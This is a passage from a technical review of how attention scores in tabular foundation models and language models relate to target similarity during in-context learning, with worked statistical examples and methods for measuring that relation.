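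For two classes of equal size with labels +1 and −1, the pooled vector is half the difference between the class means. A model can then assign the test example to the class with the nearer mean. Suppose houses of 60, 70 and 80 m² sold quickly and houses of 120, 130 and 200 m² sold slowly. A test house of 105 m² is closer to the quick-selling mean of 70 m² than to the slow-selling mean of 150 m², although its nearest neighbour, the 120 m² house, sold slowly. An attention-weighted vote with uniform weights ties three to three. If one class were larger, the vote would return that class for every test house, however accurate the model's own predictions were.

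Flattening attention in the layer that pools changes nothing, because attention there is already flat. Flattening it in earlier layers can still make predictions worse, because those layers may use selective attention to build the vectors that are pooled. This is why a prototype readout can match TabICLv2 even though TabICLv2 depends on selective attention.

A nonlinear step after attention takes the output further from a label average. Gu and colleagues study tasks in which the label is a fixed curve applied to the features' projection onto a hidden direction that changes from task to task. In their feature learner, linear attention forms a signed sum of the labels, and a learned curve converts that sum into a prediction. The number of context examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of features $p$. A kernel learner, which applies fixed nonlinear features before attention, needs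 on the order of $p^k$ examples to recover a component of degree $k$. With ten features and a cubic component, the feature learner needs about ten examples and the kernel learner about a thousand, up to constants. The advantage depends on the curve having some linear part, but it helps explain why pretraining could favor something other than similarity-weighted labels.

### Identifying the task

A model that has seen a task in pretraining could use the context only to recognise the task, then compute the answer from its weights. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found small transformers that do this. They drew $K$ Markov chains with ten states each and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from those chains. In a Markov chain, the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next.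 Each pair of consecutive states in a sequence serves as a context example, with the earlier state as its feature and the later one as its label.

The networks began by pooling almost uniformly over the sequence and predicting each state by its overall frequency. When $K$ was more than about 94 chains, they then formed an induction head, a two-layer circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed. This is the kind of retrieval that the retrieval reading describes, and it works on chains the network has never seen. But the scores match examples on their features, so two examples with the same state get equal scores however different their labels are.

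With fewer chains, the second attention layer did no matching. It spread its attention over the sequence and averaged embeddings of the neighbouring pairs,

$$\varphi = \frac1n\sum_i \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi = \psi(s_n, \varphi),$$

where the first feed-forward network helps to compute the embedding $\lambda$, and the second, $\psi$, combines the pooled vector $\varphi$ with the current state $s_n$ to produce probabilities. To check that $\varphi$ identifies the chain, Gibson and colleagues took the vector from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted with B's transition probabilities. Linear decoders suggested that $\varphi$ encodes how likely each known chain is, rather than the transition frequencies in the sequence. Label averaging cannot explain this, because the probabilities come from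 the weights.

Near the threshold of 94 chains, the random seed determined whether networks trained on the same chains memorised them or formed an induction head. Slowing the induction head's growth roughly doubled the threshold, and supplying the chain's true identity raised it tenfold. Both results support the explanation that two circuits compete during training and the one that gets ahead early suppresses the other. Networks just above the threshold could also form an induction head first and later replace it with memorised chains, up to an estimated limit of about 7,000 chains. Two models with the same architecture, or two checkpoints of the same model, can therefore use different mechanisms.

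Pooling can also work for tasks the model has not memorised. Gibson and colleagues forced the second layer to attend uniformly, which rules out an induction head. They still obtained all four of their training phases, which include accurate prediction for new chains, when the internal vectors had about 100 entries, one for each pair of states. With a large enough vector, $\varphi$ can carry the transition statistics themselves, and the feed-forward network can read off the relevant ones.

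These are tiny networks trained on artificial sequences, and Gibson and colleagues note that nobody has yet found the matching circuit in a large language model. Terms also differ in work on language models. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses "task recognition" for identifying the possible labels and "task learning" for learning which inputs go with which label. A language model that has only recognised the labels "positive" and "negative" has not yet learned which way round a prompt uses them.

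### Similarity built up over layers

In a deep network, the comparison may not happen in any one place. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, trained attention-only transformers with one head per layer to classify points with seven features into three classes from 64 context examples. The raw weights showed little structure, so they trained a second version in which every layer randomly permutes the feature and label coordinates, applies attention and undoes the permutation, which prevents the network from relying on arbitrary coordinates. The two versions' predicted probabilities, averaged over training runs, agreed almost exactly ($R^2$ above 0.98), and the permuted version's weights were simple enough to interpret.

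In the algorithm they extracted, the score of context example $i$ for the test example at layer $\ell$ is

$$s_i^{(\ell)} = \alpha_\ell\, x_*^{(\ell)}\!\cdot x_i^{(\ell)} + \gamma_\ell\, y_*^{(\ell)}\!\cdot y_i^{(\ell)},$$

a mixture of feature similarity and label agreement, with the label vectors centred across classes. The resulting attention weights then update both the features and the labels of the test example. Context examples update one another in the same way, so those with the same label can drift together even if their raw features were far apart. Much of the work of separating the classes thus happens in attention between context examples, which an investigator who records only the test example's scores will miss.

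The test example starts with a zero label vector, so its attention in the first layer depends only on features. Suppose that layer divides its attention 60 to 40 between two classes. With the constants from one of Lutz and colleagues' simulations ($\gamma = 5$ and a label update of 0.1), examples of the favoured class gain about 0.1 in score at the next layer, and this advantage compounds over later layers. By the last layers, the scores largely reflect the label the model is about to predict. They will correlate with target similarity whenever the prediction is right, but that correlation is partly a consequence of the prediction, so it is weak evidence about how the model found the answer. Cases where the model is wrong are more informative, because different examples then match the prediction and the target.

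Another of their experiments rules out simple label averaging. They fixed the number of labelled examples at eight and added up to 120 unlabelled ones, which add nothing to an average of labels. Accuracy still rose from about 75% to over 80%, while logistic regression on the eight labelled examples stayed flat. The unlabelled examples help by showing where the clusters lie.

Lutz and colleagues call gradient descent a misleading abstraction for in-context classification. This need not conflict with what He and colleagues found for regression, since the tasks and architectures differ. The extracted algorithm approximates the original network's outputs with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, and the networks lacked feed-forward layers and multiple heads.

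### Scores that track targets without driving the prediction

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the model uses a head because its scores track the targets. The head's value vectors may carry nothing that later layers use, or another head may cancel its output. The head may also duplicate what other parts of the model compute.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, produced a related mismatch on purpose. They trained some language models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text and others, with the same amount of compute, on text mixed with short random sequences that repeat themselves. The repetitions reliably increased the activity of induction heads, but few-shot performance barely changed. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on the best mixture averaged 24.3 on 14 standard benchmarks, against 24.2 for the model trained on ordinary text,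 and the ordinary-text model did best on tests of simple functions such as capitalising a word.

Removing the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores did more harm than removing random heads, so the models did use these heads. The relative loss was greatest in the models trained only on ordinary text, without the added repetition meant to encourage induction heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that the added repetition made induction activity more spread out and redundant. Induction scores measure the copying of repeated tokens rather than label similarity, but like query-key scores, they can be high without the model depending heavily on the heads that produce them.

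*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes in-context learning mainly to function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a representation of the task. It finds little overlap between these and induction heads, but function-vector heads also have fairly high induction scores, so the two types are not fully distinct.

Redundancy also complicates the interventions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that the effect of removing several heads is not the sum of their separate effects, because one head may compensate for the loss of another. If flattening a single head leaves the predictions unchanged, the model may still depend on the group formed by that head and its substitutes, so flattening them together is the better test.

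### The pattern each mechanism should leave

The table gives the results expected from measuring a test example's scores in one layer, taking an attention-weighted vote with them, and then flattening the attention. Each expectation is derived from a mechanism, but a real model may combine several. Pooling and task identification look alike on all three measures. Swapping in the pooled vector from another context only partly separates them, because it changes the answer in both cases. A better test is whether the model can learn a task unlike any in its pretraining. Changing individual labels can expose other differences, including weights that depend on the labels.

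| Mechanism | Score-target correlation | Accuracy of the attention-weighted vote | Effect of flattening attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the labels of similar examples | Positive | Close to the model's | Large loss |
| Signed regression with opposing heads | Opposite signs in opposing heads, weak for some test examples | Poor, since each head's average stays near the mean label | Large loss, even though attention looks nearly flat |
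| Pooling, with the comparison afterwards | Near zero | Near that of the mean label or most common class | Little change in the pooling layer, possible loss in earlier layers |
| Task identification | Near zero in the pooling layer | Near that of the mean label or most common class | Little change in the pooling layer, possible loss in earlier layers |
| Similarity built up over layers | Often weak early and stronger late | Low early, possibly high late | Possibly small for one layer, large for all layers together |
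| Tracking scores that the prediction does not use | Positive | Possibly high | No change, even when likely substitutes are flattened too |

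## How to measure whether query-key scores track target similarity

To test whether query-key scores track target similarity in house sales, an investigator needs, for each pair of a test house and a sold house, the query-key score and a measure of how close the two prices are. The procedure has six steps.

1. Run the model on a dataset with known test targets, keeping those targets out of the input. Tabular packages often combine several models or passes, each with its own scores, so switch this off, as Biloš and colleagues did for Mitra.
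2. Choose a layer, a head and the positions to compare. For TabPFNv2 this includes choosing a column stream, and Biloš and colleagues used that of the target column.
3. Record the scores before the softmax, but after every other operation on the queries and keys. For example, *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a TabPFN decoder that scales the query vector according to the length of the context. Omitting that factor would keep the order of the scores but give the wrong attention weights.
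4. Compute target similarity. For classes, it is 1 if the context label equals the test example's true class and 0 otherwise. For numbers, it is $-|y_i - y_*|$, where $y_*$ is the true target, so a perfect match gets 0 and everything else is negative.
5. Compute a statistic, such as a rank correlation, separately for each test example.
6. Average the statistic over the test examples in each dataset, then over datasets. Test examples from one table share the same context, so a thousand of them are not a thousand independent observations. Biloš and colleagues average over random seeds within a dataset first, and get confidence intervals by resampling whole datasets.

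Scores and attention weights rank the context examples identically. But the weights are exponentials of the scores, so a few large ones dominate any statistic that depends on their size, and very small ones can round to zero and create false ties. If a statistic needs the weights, an investigator studying a language model has to rescale them to sum to one over the context examples, because heads also attend to other tokens. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, found that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, directs most of its attention to the last few tokens of the test example and a good deal to the first few tokens of the prompt. The context examples' total share of attention is also worth reporting, because a head could rank them perfectly while giving them only 1% of its attention.

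### One score per example in a text prompt

A context example in a prompt is several tokens long, and how an investigator combines the tokens' scores can reverse a ranking of examples. Han and colleagues take the largest attention weight on any token of the example. Zou, Jia and colleagues (2026) use query-key scores to pick out relevant video frames in *Attention Itself Could Retrieve. RetrieveVGGT*. They average the query vectors and the key vectors over each frame, leaving out special tokens, and then take the dot product, which equals the average score over all pairs of tokens.

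The rule for combining token scores into one score per example can change which example ranks higher. Suppose the three tokens of one example have scores of 3, 0 and 0, and the three tokens of another have 1.5 each. The second example has the higher average, 1.5 against 1, but the first has the higher maximum. The first also gets more attention in total, because the exponentials of its scores sum to 22.1, against 13.4. The logarithm of that sum is the most faithful single score because it reproduces the example's share of attention, but it increases with length. An example with twice as many tokens, all with the same score, gets twice the attention. Using only the token that holds the label avoids this problem but misses any attention to the features. Investigators should choose the rule before they see the results.

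Most current language models use rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text, so the score also depends partly on the distance between the two tokens. *TriAttention* (2026) predicts scores from only this distance and each head's average query and key. Across heads in three model families, the predicted and actual scores had a mean correlation above 0.5. A context example can therefore score highly just because of its distance from the end of the prompt, and if it happens to share the test example's class, the head will seem to track targets.

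Averaging each example's scores over different orderings of the context removes most of the direct effect of position. With eight examples, eight cyclic shifts of the list put each example in each position once. Computing the scores from the query and key vectors before rotary position embedding is applied would also remove this effect, but the softmax does not receive those scores.

### Why the correlation has to be computed within each test example

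Take three context examples labelled 11, 12 and 13 and two test examples with targets of 10 and 0.

| Test target | Scores | Target similarity | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 1, 0 | −1, −2, −3 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 0 | 12, 11, 10 | −11, −12, −13 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

Within each test example, the correlation between the scores and target similarity is +1. Pooling all six pairs gives a correlation of about −0.95, because the test example with the higher scores has a target far from every label. Using ranks instead of raw values doesn't help much, since the pooled rank correlation is still −0.54.

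The gap of 10 between the two sets of scores has no effect on the model. Adding a constant $c$ to every score for one test example multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, and the softmax divides that factor out. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) lists this invariance among the exact symmetries of attention.

Such offsets arise easily. *WildCat* (2026), a paper on faster attention, points out that subtracting the same vector from every key doesn't change attention. Adding a vector $b$ to every key adds $q \cdot b/\sqrt d$ to each score, an amount that depends on the test example but not on the context example. A bias term in the key projection adds such a vector. In a network without rotary embeddings, the training loss doesn't depend on this term, so the bias can produce large, meaningless score differences between test examples.

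Pooling the attention weights instead of the scores removes the offsets, but test examples still differ in how close their targets are to the labels, and these differences overwhelm the pattern within each one. In the table, the weights are the same for both test examples while the target similarities differ by 10, so the pooled correlation is only about 0.16, although the correlation within each test example is 0.97. *TriAttention* computes its correlations separately for each query vector and then averages them, which is the right order here too.

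Averaging the correlation over test examples can also mislead when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose a head gives every context example of the common class a score 2 higher than the rest, regardless of the test example. The correlation with target similarity is +1 for a test example of the common class and −1 for any other. In one of the datasets that Biloš and colleagues use, 93% of rows belong to one class, so this head would average about 0.86 despite doing no matching. Averaging within each true class first, and then over classes, gives zero.

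### Why the cosine of query and key is unsafe

Cosine similarity, a common way to compare vectors inside a network, is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For $q = (1, 1)$ and $k = (1, 0)$, the dot product is 1 and the cosine is about 0.71. For $q = (10, 1)$ and $k = (0.1, 0)$, the dot product is also 1, but the cosine is about 0.995.

The second pair is the first pair with the query's first entry multiplied by 10 and the key's first entry divided by 10. Anyone can make this change to every query and key in a head by rescaling one row of $W_Q$ and the matching row of $W_K$. All the scores stay the same, and so do the attention weights and the model's output. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) gives the general version. For any invertible matrix $P$,

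$$(Pq)\cdot(P^{-\top}k) = q^\top P^\top P^{-\top} k = q\cdot k .$$

A model therefore has infinitely many equivalent versions with different cosines, and training happens to produce one of them. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show the same problem in simple recommendation models, where the cosines can be arbitrary or can depend on the penalty on large weights during training. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes the problem to how the vectors are trained, because constraining them to unit length during training removes the freedom to change the cosines without changing the model's behavior. In attention, the cosine is safe to use if the network rescales all queries and keys to a common length just before the dot product, because the score is then proportional to the cosine. If the network applies learned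 multipliers to each entry after the rescaling, the freedom returns.

Rotary embeddings restrict the rewriting but don't prevent it. They rotate the entries of a vector in pairs, so both entries of a pair need the same factor. In *TriAttention*'s formula for the score, each pair contributes an amount proportional to the product of the query's and key's lengths in that pair. Multiplying one length by 10 and dividing the other by 10 therefore leaves the score unchanged. For example, the vectors $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0,0)$ become $(10,0,1,0)$ and $(0.1,0,0,0)$, and the cosine again goes from 0.71 to 0.995. Some models also share one set of keys among several query heads, so all those heads need the same change.

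*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) checks a measurement by rewriting the model, confirming that its outputs are unchanged, and measuring again. This check would suit almost any measurement. Kim applied it to gradient size, a common way to rank heads by importance. Two equivalent versions of one sentiment classifier led to pruning decisions that differed in four of 22 heads, and the pruned models had accuracies of 51% and 95%. Raw gradient size is therefore a bad way to decide which heads to study.

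Query-key scores pass the audit, but the length of a key and its distance from the query do not. In the example above, the squared distance goes from 1 to 99. A score splits exactly into a Gaussian factor and a key-length factor in every version of a model, but the size of each factor depends on the version, which limits what one can infer from the split. Even within one version, the cosine leaves out the length of the key, which affects the attention weights.

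### Four statistics and what they miss

Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks. Precision among the top $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring context examples that have the test example's class. For numerical targets, we can count how many of the $k$ highest-scoring examples are also among the $k$ examples whose labels are closest to the test example's.

The third statistic is the attention on examples of the right class, minus that class's base rate. If $n_c$ of the $n$ context examples have the test example's class, it is

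$$E = \sum_{i:\,y_i = y_*} \alpha_i \;-\; \frac{n_c}{n}.$$

Uniform attention gives zero. A numerical counterpart is the plain average of the label gaps $|y_i - y_*|$ minus their attention-weighted average.

Kernel-target alignment comes from Cristianini, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2001), in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*. It compares a matrix of similarities $K$ with a matrix of ideal similarities $T$, whose entries are 1 for a pair from the same class and −1 for a pair from different classes:

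$$A = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} T_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}^2}} .$$

Kernel alignment was designed for kernels that compare one set of examples with itself. For attention, the rows of $K$ can be test examples, the columns context examples and the entries query-key scores, but then each row's offset affects the alignment. For the two test examples with targets of 10 and 0, the alignment is about −0.98 if $T$ is minus the absolute difference between targets. Subtracting each row's mean from both matrices first changes it to +1. Centring also keeps uneven classes from inflating the alignment. Without it, a kernel that gives every pair the same similarity has an alignment of 0.64 with the labels when 90% of the examples belong to one of two classes.

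Two invented heads show how far the statistics can diverge. Each head scores the same ten context examples, four of which have the test example's class. The sharp head scores one of those four at 5, the other three at −1 and the remaining six examples at 0. The broad head scores all four at 0.5 and the other six at 0.

| Statistic | Sharp head | Broad head |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | −0.49 | 1.00 |
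| Precision in the top 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision in the top 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Right-class attention minus base rate | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Kernel-target alignment, centred | 0.15 | 1.00 |

The sharp head would be far more useful for an attention-weighted vote, since it puts 96% of its attention on the right class, against 52% for the broad head. Yet its Spearman correlation is negative, because that measure counts every rank equally, including those of examples that get almost no attention. This matters in practice because at layer 9 of TabPFNv2, the largest attention weight averages 0.925, and several hundred other rows share the rest.

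For classes, Spearman correlation also can't reach 1 when the scores are all different, because target similarity takes only two values. With ten context examples, perfect separation gives 0.87 if five have the right class and only 0.52 if one does, so averages over datasets with different class sizes are hard to interpret. This problem doesn't affect the probability that a randomly chosen example of the right class outscores a randomly chosen example of another class. That probability is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance, whatever the class sizes.

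Precision among the top $k$ covers only the highest-scoring examples, which matter most for retrieval, but it depends on the choice of $k$ and doesn't measure how attention is divided among those examples. It also needs to be compared with the class's base rate, because a precision of 0.5 is five times chance for a class that makes up a tenth of the context but no better than chance for one that makes up half.

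The excess of right-class attention comes closest to what an attention-weighted vote uses. However, it is the same whether the attention falls on one right-class example or is spread over fifty, and its maximum is small for a common class. With a base rate of 0.93, putting all attention on the right class gives an excess of only 0.07. Dividing by the largest possible value, $1 - n_c/n$, fixes that, but makes the result erratic for classes that fill nearly the whole context. The excess also depends on how sharp the attention is. Doubling all the broad head's scores raises the excess from 0.12 to 0.24 without changing their ranking.

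Kernel-target alignment sums over all pairs, and most pairs are far apart, so it can reveal little about close matches. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (Weng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) shows this for centred kernel alignment, which applies the same formula, with centring, to the similarity matrices of an image model and a text model. Giving every image the caption of a similar image cut the models' success at ranking an image's assigned caption first to about a tenth of its original value, but the alignment was still 0.66. This was higher than the 0.46 obtained by shuffling captions at random while keeping 80% of the original pairs. Pairs of captions that were among each other's ten nearest made up 1.7% of all pairs and contributed 0.26% of the sum. A head could likewise align well with the targets by separating cheap houses from expensive ones, without being able to find the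 sale closest in price.

Test examples with widely spread scores also dominate the sum. Computing the centred alignment separately for each row prevents this and makes it the ordinary Pearson correlation within a test example. The scores between context examples form a square matrix, and all the labels are known, but in a tabular model the query and key vectors can both already contain their examples' labels. A high alignment between context examples may therefore only show that the head compares two labels it has been given.

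No single statistic is enough. For classes, a rank-based measure shows whether the head separates them, and the excess attention on the right class shows how much attention benefits from that separation. Together, these two measures cover most of what matters for classes.

### Separating target similarity from input similarity

Houses with similar floor areas tend to sell for similar prices, so a head that compares only floor areas will show a positive correlation with target similarity. Partial correlation estimates what is left after accounting for this. If $r_{s\tau}$ is the correlation between scores and target similarity, $r_{sx}$ that between scores and input similarity, and $r_{\tau x}$ that between target similarity and input similarity, then

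$$r_{s\tau\cdot x} = \frac{r_{s\tau} - r_{sx}\,r_{\tau x}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sx}^2)(1-r_{\tau x}^2)}} .$$

If $r_{s\tau} = 0.4$, $r_{sx} = 0.8$ and $r_{\tau x} = 0.5$, the numerator is zero, so input similarity accounts for all of the correlation between the scores and target similarity. If $r_{s\tau}$ is still 0.4 but $r_{sx} = 0.6$ and $r_{\tau x} = 0.3$, the partial correlation is about 0.29.

The result depends on how well the measure of input similarity matches the one the head uses. A head might compare houses by the logarithm of floor area, or by two columns out of ten. Distance over all the raw features would then miss part of what the head does, and that part could look like target tracking. A regression with several measures of similarity is safer. Biloš and colleagues fit one for each test row in TabPFNv2, predicting attention from three kinds of input similarity and the distance between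 the representations one layer earlier. Adding target similarity to such a regression would show whether it explains variation in attention that the other predictors don't.

Shuffling within groups makes fewer assumptions. An investigator groups the context examples into bands at roughly equal distance from the test example, shuffles the labels within each band, and recomputes the statistic. This keeps the broad relation between distance and label. If the actual statistic is no higher than those from the shuffled labels, the head tracks target similarity only to the extent that distance predicts it. Weng and colleagues similarly swap captions between similar images, because random swaps would destroy the broad structure as well as the exact match.

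Synthetic targets can separate input similarity from target similarity. With $y = \sin(2\pi x)$, a test example at $x = 0.25$ has a target of 1. A context example at $x = 0.75$ has a label of −1, while one at $x = 1.25$ is twice as far away but has a label of 1. A head that tracks input similarity scores the example at 0.75 higher, while a head that tracks target similarity scores the one at 1.25 higher.

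XOR targets do the same for classes. The class is 1 if two features have opposite signs and 0 if they have the same sign. Suppose the context examples cluster at the four corners (±1, ±1) and the test example is at (1, 1), so its class is 0. The corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are 2 units away and belong to class 1. The opposite corner, (−1, −1), is about 2.8 units away and belongs to class 0. Comparing the opposite corner's scores with those of the two adjacent corners therefore separates target similarity from feature similarity. Examples in the test example's own corner are close by both measures, so the statistic should exclude them, but they have to stay in the context because the other three corners don't determine the class of the fourth. Biloš and colleagues include a 250-row XOR table in their benchmark, but an overall accuracy or correlation on it would not isolate this comparison.

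Checking whether a model can find duplicates can't replace these tests. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (Shaheen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong link between a tabular model's performance and its ability to retrieve points within its own context. That result is relevant to retrieval in general, but an exact copy of a row is nearest in its features and, unless the labels are noisy, in its target as well, so finding the copy doesn't show which kind of similarity the scores track.

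### Alignment that results from the prediction

Late-layer scores can also track target similarity because a head compares the context labels with a provisional prediction, as in the algorithm Lutz and colleagues extracted.

*RowNet* (2026) builds this step into a model for tabular regression. Its first stage scores rows by their features and averages their labels into a coarse prediction $\hat y$. The second stage adds measures of how close each label is to that prediction, one of which is, apart from a tiny constant, $\exp(-|y_i - \hat y|/|\hat y|)$. Suppose the first stage predicts 12.3 for the test house, and houses A, B and C sold for 10, 12 and 30. The measure is 0.83 for A, 0.98 for B and 0.24 for C. If the test house sells for 12, ranking the houses by this measure matches their ranking by target similarity perfectly. If it sells for 29, the rank correlation between the two is −0.5.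 The measure has the same values in both cases, so the correlation depends entirely on whether the first stage's prediction was right.

Three checks help in a model whose stages are less explicit. The simplest is to compute every statistic twice, once with the true target and once with the model's prediction, and to examine the model's errors separately. For an accurate model, the two versions are nearly the same overall. With 87% accuracy on 1,000 test examples, the prediction differs from the true target on only 130. If the scores favor the predicted class on those errors, they track the model's prediction rather than the true target. This doesn't show which came first, because a head that retrieves the wrong examples could either cause the wrong prediction or reflect it.

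To get some evidence on that, an investigator can train a linear classifier on the test examples' vectors at each layer, and check whether the scores align with the targets before the layer where the classifier can first recover the prediction. In TabPFNv2, the accuracy of such classifiers jumps from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9, and the attention in layer 9 uses the vectors from layer 8. A linear classifier's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing, though, because the model could store it in a nonlinear form.

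An investigator can also take the label out of the key by removing one context example, feeding it back in as an unlabelled row, and applying the head's key projection to the resulting vector. The score with the test example then can't depend on a direct comparison with the removed example's label. Because the head usually computes keys from labelled rows, a drop in alignment is weaker evidence against tracking target similarity than continued alignment is for it.

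Han and colleagues avoid circularity in a different way, by measuring prediction similarity without the context, so that context labels can't affect the result. They give the language model each text on its own, record the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, and take the dot product of the two texts' probabilities. However, the dot product can be higher when one of the predictions is more confident. If there are only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have a dot product of 0.52 with themselves but 0.6 with probabilities of 1 and 0, so a text with a confident prediction can count as more similar than an identical text. A distance between the two sets of probabilities would not have this flaw.

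### Shuffled labels, untrained networks and the best head

There are two kinds of shuffling, and they test different parts of the measurement. In the first, the investigator runs the model once and permutes the context labels only in the analysis. Repeating the permutation gives the range of values that the statistic takes by chance. Biloš and colleagues use 1,000 permutations per dataset to test the attention-weighted vote. Each permutation should apply to all test examples. Some context examples may get high scores from every test example, for instance because their key vectors are long, and permuting separately for each test example would average out this effect and make chance results look smaller than they are.

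The second kind changes the model's input. The investigator shuffles all the labels in the table, including the test targets, and reruns the model. The context now has no information about the test targets, so once the classes are weighted equally, the scores should not correlate with target similarity on average, whatever the model does. If they do, the pipeline is probably leaking the test targets. The scores can still correlate strongly with the model's own prediction, because a head can retrieve an example or match a provisional answer even when the labels are random.

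Comparing a trained network with an untrained one helps show how much of a result comes from the architecture. Biloš and colleagues report each linear classifier's accuracy alongside the accuracy of the same classifier on a copy of the model with random transformer weights, and the same control works for query-key scores. If the query and key projections are random and independent, the correlation between scores and target similarity should average about zero over many initialisations. Any one random head can still have a sizeable correlation, positive or negative, especially in a table with few informative columns. The control therefore needs a full set of random heads, so that the highest correlation among the trained heads can be compared with the highest among the random ones.

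This matters most when an investigator searches for the best head. TabPFNv2 has 72 heads for attention across rows, and GPT-J has 448 heads. If no head tracked target similarity, and the heads' average correlations varied independently around zero with a standard error of 0.05, the highest of 72 would be about 0.12 and the highest of 448 about 0.15. An investigator might mistake either for a weak but real effect.

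The remedy is to choose the head on some data and report its result on other data. Splitting by dataset is better than splitting one table's test examples, because those examples share the same keys. In Han and colleagues' results on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, the head that best reproduced GPT-J's predictions on that dataset matched 84% of them, while the head with the best average over six datasets matched 71%. Part of that gap may be real specialisation rather than luck. Choosing a head on half of the film reviews and testing it on the other half, then on a different dataset, would distinguish the two.

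## Attention and label similarity in language models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) described induction heads, the first documented case of attention heads in a language model matching a pattern earlier in the text and copying what came next. The circuit takes two layers. In the first, a head adds information about the preceding token to each position's vector. In the second, the induction head compares the current token with that information. If a text contains "Lake Geneva" and later "Lake" again, the query at the second "Lake" matches the key at "Geneva", which encodes that "Lake" came before it. The head therefore attends to "Geneva" and makes it more likely as the next token.

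As Han and colleagues point out, the 2022 paper measured in-context learning by how much a model's error falls over the later tokens of a text, not by its accuracy on labelled examples. Matching identical tokens isn't enough to classify a new film review. If every line of a prompt has the form "review: label", a colon precedes every label. A head that matched only on the colon would attend equally to all the labels, so its output would always favor the most common one. For the head to favor the labels of similar reviews, earlier layers would have to add information about each review to the vectors it compares.

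### A theorem about Bayesian prediction

Han and colleagues propose that language models do this, and that the result is kernel regression. Their theorem is about an ideal Bayesian predictor rather than a transformer. It assumes that the pretraining text comes from a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes at random from token to token and determines how likely each token is. It also assumes that each task has its own starting state, that the delimiter between context examples, such as a new line, returns the process to a starting state, and that the tasks produce text different enough for a long prompt to identify the right task.

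Reading a text $x$ changes the probabilities of the hidden states, and a matrix records that change. Let $t_x$ be the entries of this matrix written as one long vector, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of these vectors over pretraining text. The kernel is

$$K(x, x') = t_x^\top \Sigma^{-1} t_{x'} .$$

The theorem bounds the gap between the Bayesian prediction and the $K$-weighted average of the context labels. One part of the bound shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. The other part doesn't shrink, and it is larger when the task's text differs more from pretraining text in general, so the two predictions converge fully only for tasks that resemble the pretraining data.

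This kernel looks more like linear regression than a softmax. The assumptions don't require $K$ to be positive, and the proof divides the weighted labels by $n$, not by the sum of the kernel values as the theorem does. For example, if each $t_x$ is a single number, with context examples at −1, 0 and 1 and a test example at 2, then $\Sigma$ is 2/3 and the kernel values are −3, 0 and 3. Dividing by $n = 3$ gives weights of −1, 0 and 1, which are the least-squares weights from the example with $y = 2x$. The theorem's formula would divide by zero, because the kernel values sum to zero.

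The proof also relies on task identification. With enough examples, the Bayesian predictor assigns almost all its probability to the correct task and uses that task's label probabilities, which the weighted label average also approaches. The theorem therefore shows that the two methods agree on long prompts, so a network's predictions on those prompts don't show which method it uses.

Han and colleagues give a reason to expect a network to average the labels. The direct Bayesian calculation multiplies a chain of matrices that gets longer with the prompt, so a network with a fixed number of layers can't complete it for long enough prompts. One attention layer can average the labels once earlier layers have encoded the texts. However, pooling also takes only one attention layer, and the small networks that Gibson and colleagues trained on Markov chains identified their task that way.

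### Rebuilding GPT-J's answers from its attention

The experiments use GPT-J, a model from 2021 with 28 layers of 16 heads each. The main dataset is SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Han and colleagues first recorded where GPT-J attends just before it produces the test sentence's label. They stretched or shrank every text to 30 tokens to average the attention over the whole dataset. Besides the attention near the test sentence and at the start of the prompt, attention was clearly concentrated on the label tokens of the context examples.

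A model that averages labels must attend to them, but so must a model that only identifies which labels the prompt uses. Attention averaged over the dataset also cannot show whether labels of the correct class receive more attention than the others.

In the second, more informative experiment, Han and colleagues took an attention-weighted vote over the context labels for each head and compared the winner with GPT-J's output and with the true label. The best head, in layer 17, matched GPT-J's output 89.2% of the time and the true label 86.4% of the time. Both figures are somewhat inflated because this head was the best of 448. The other heads with high agreement were in neighbouring layers, which fits the idea that earlier layers encode the texts and a few later ones combine the labels.

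The figures in the October 2023 version of the paper conflict. GPT-J's accuracy on SST-2 is 89.6% in the text but 80.5% in a table. The text also gives the best head's accuracy against the true labels as 86.4%, but in the tables that figure is its match with GPT-J's output, and its accuracy is 78.9%. The journal version, *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has a more cautious title, and its abstract offers a "perspective" where the earlier one proposed a hypothesis. The abstract still includes the claim that attention and internal features match kernel regression, but it gives no numbers.

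The 2023 tables cover six tasks. In MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The last three tasks involve classifying tweets.

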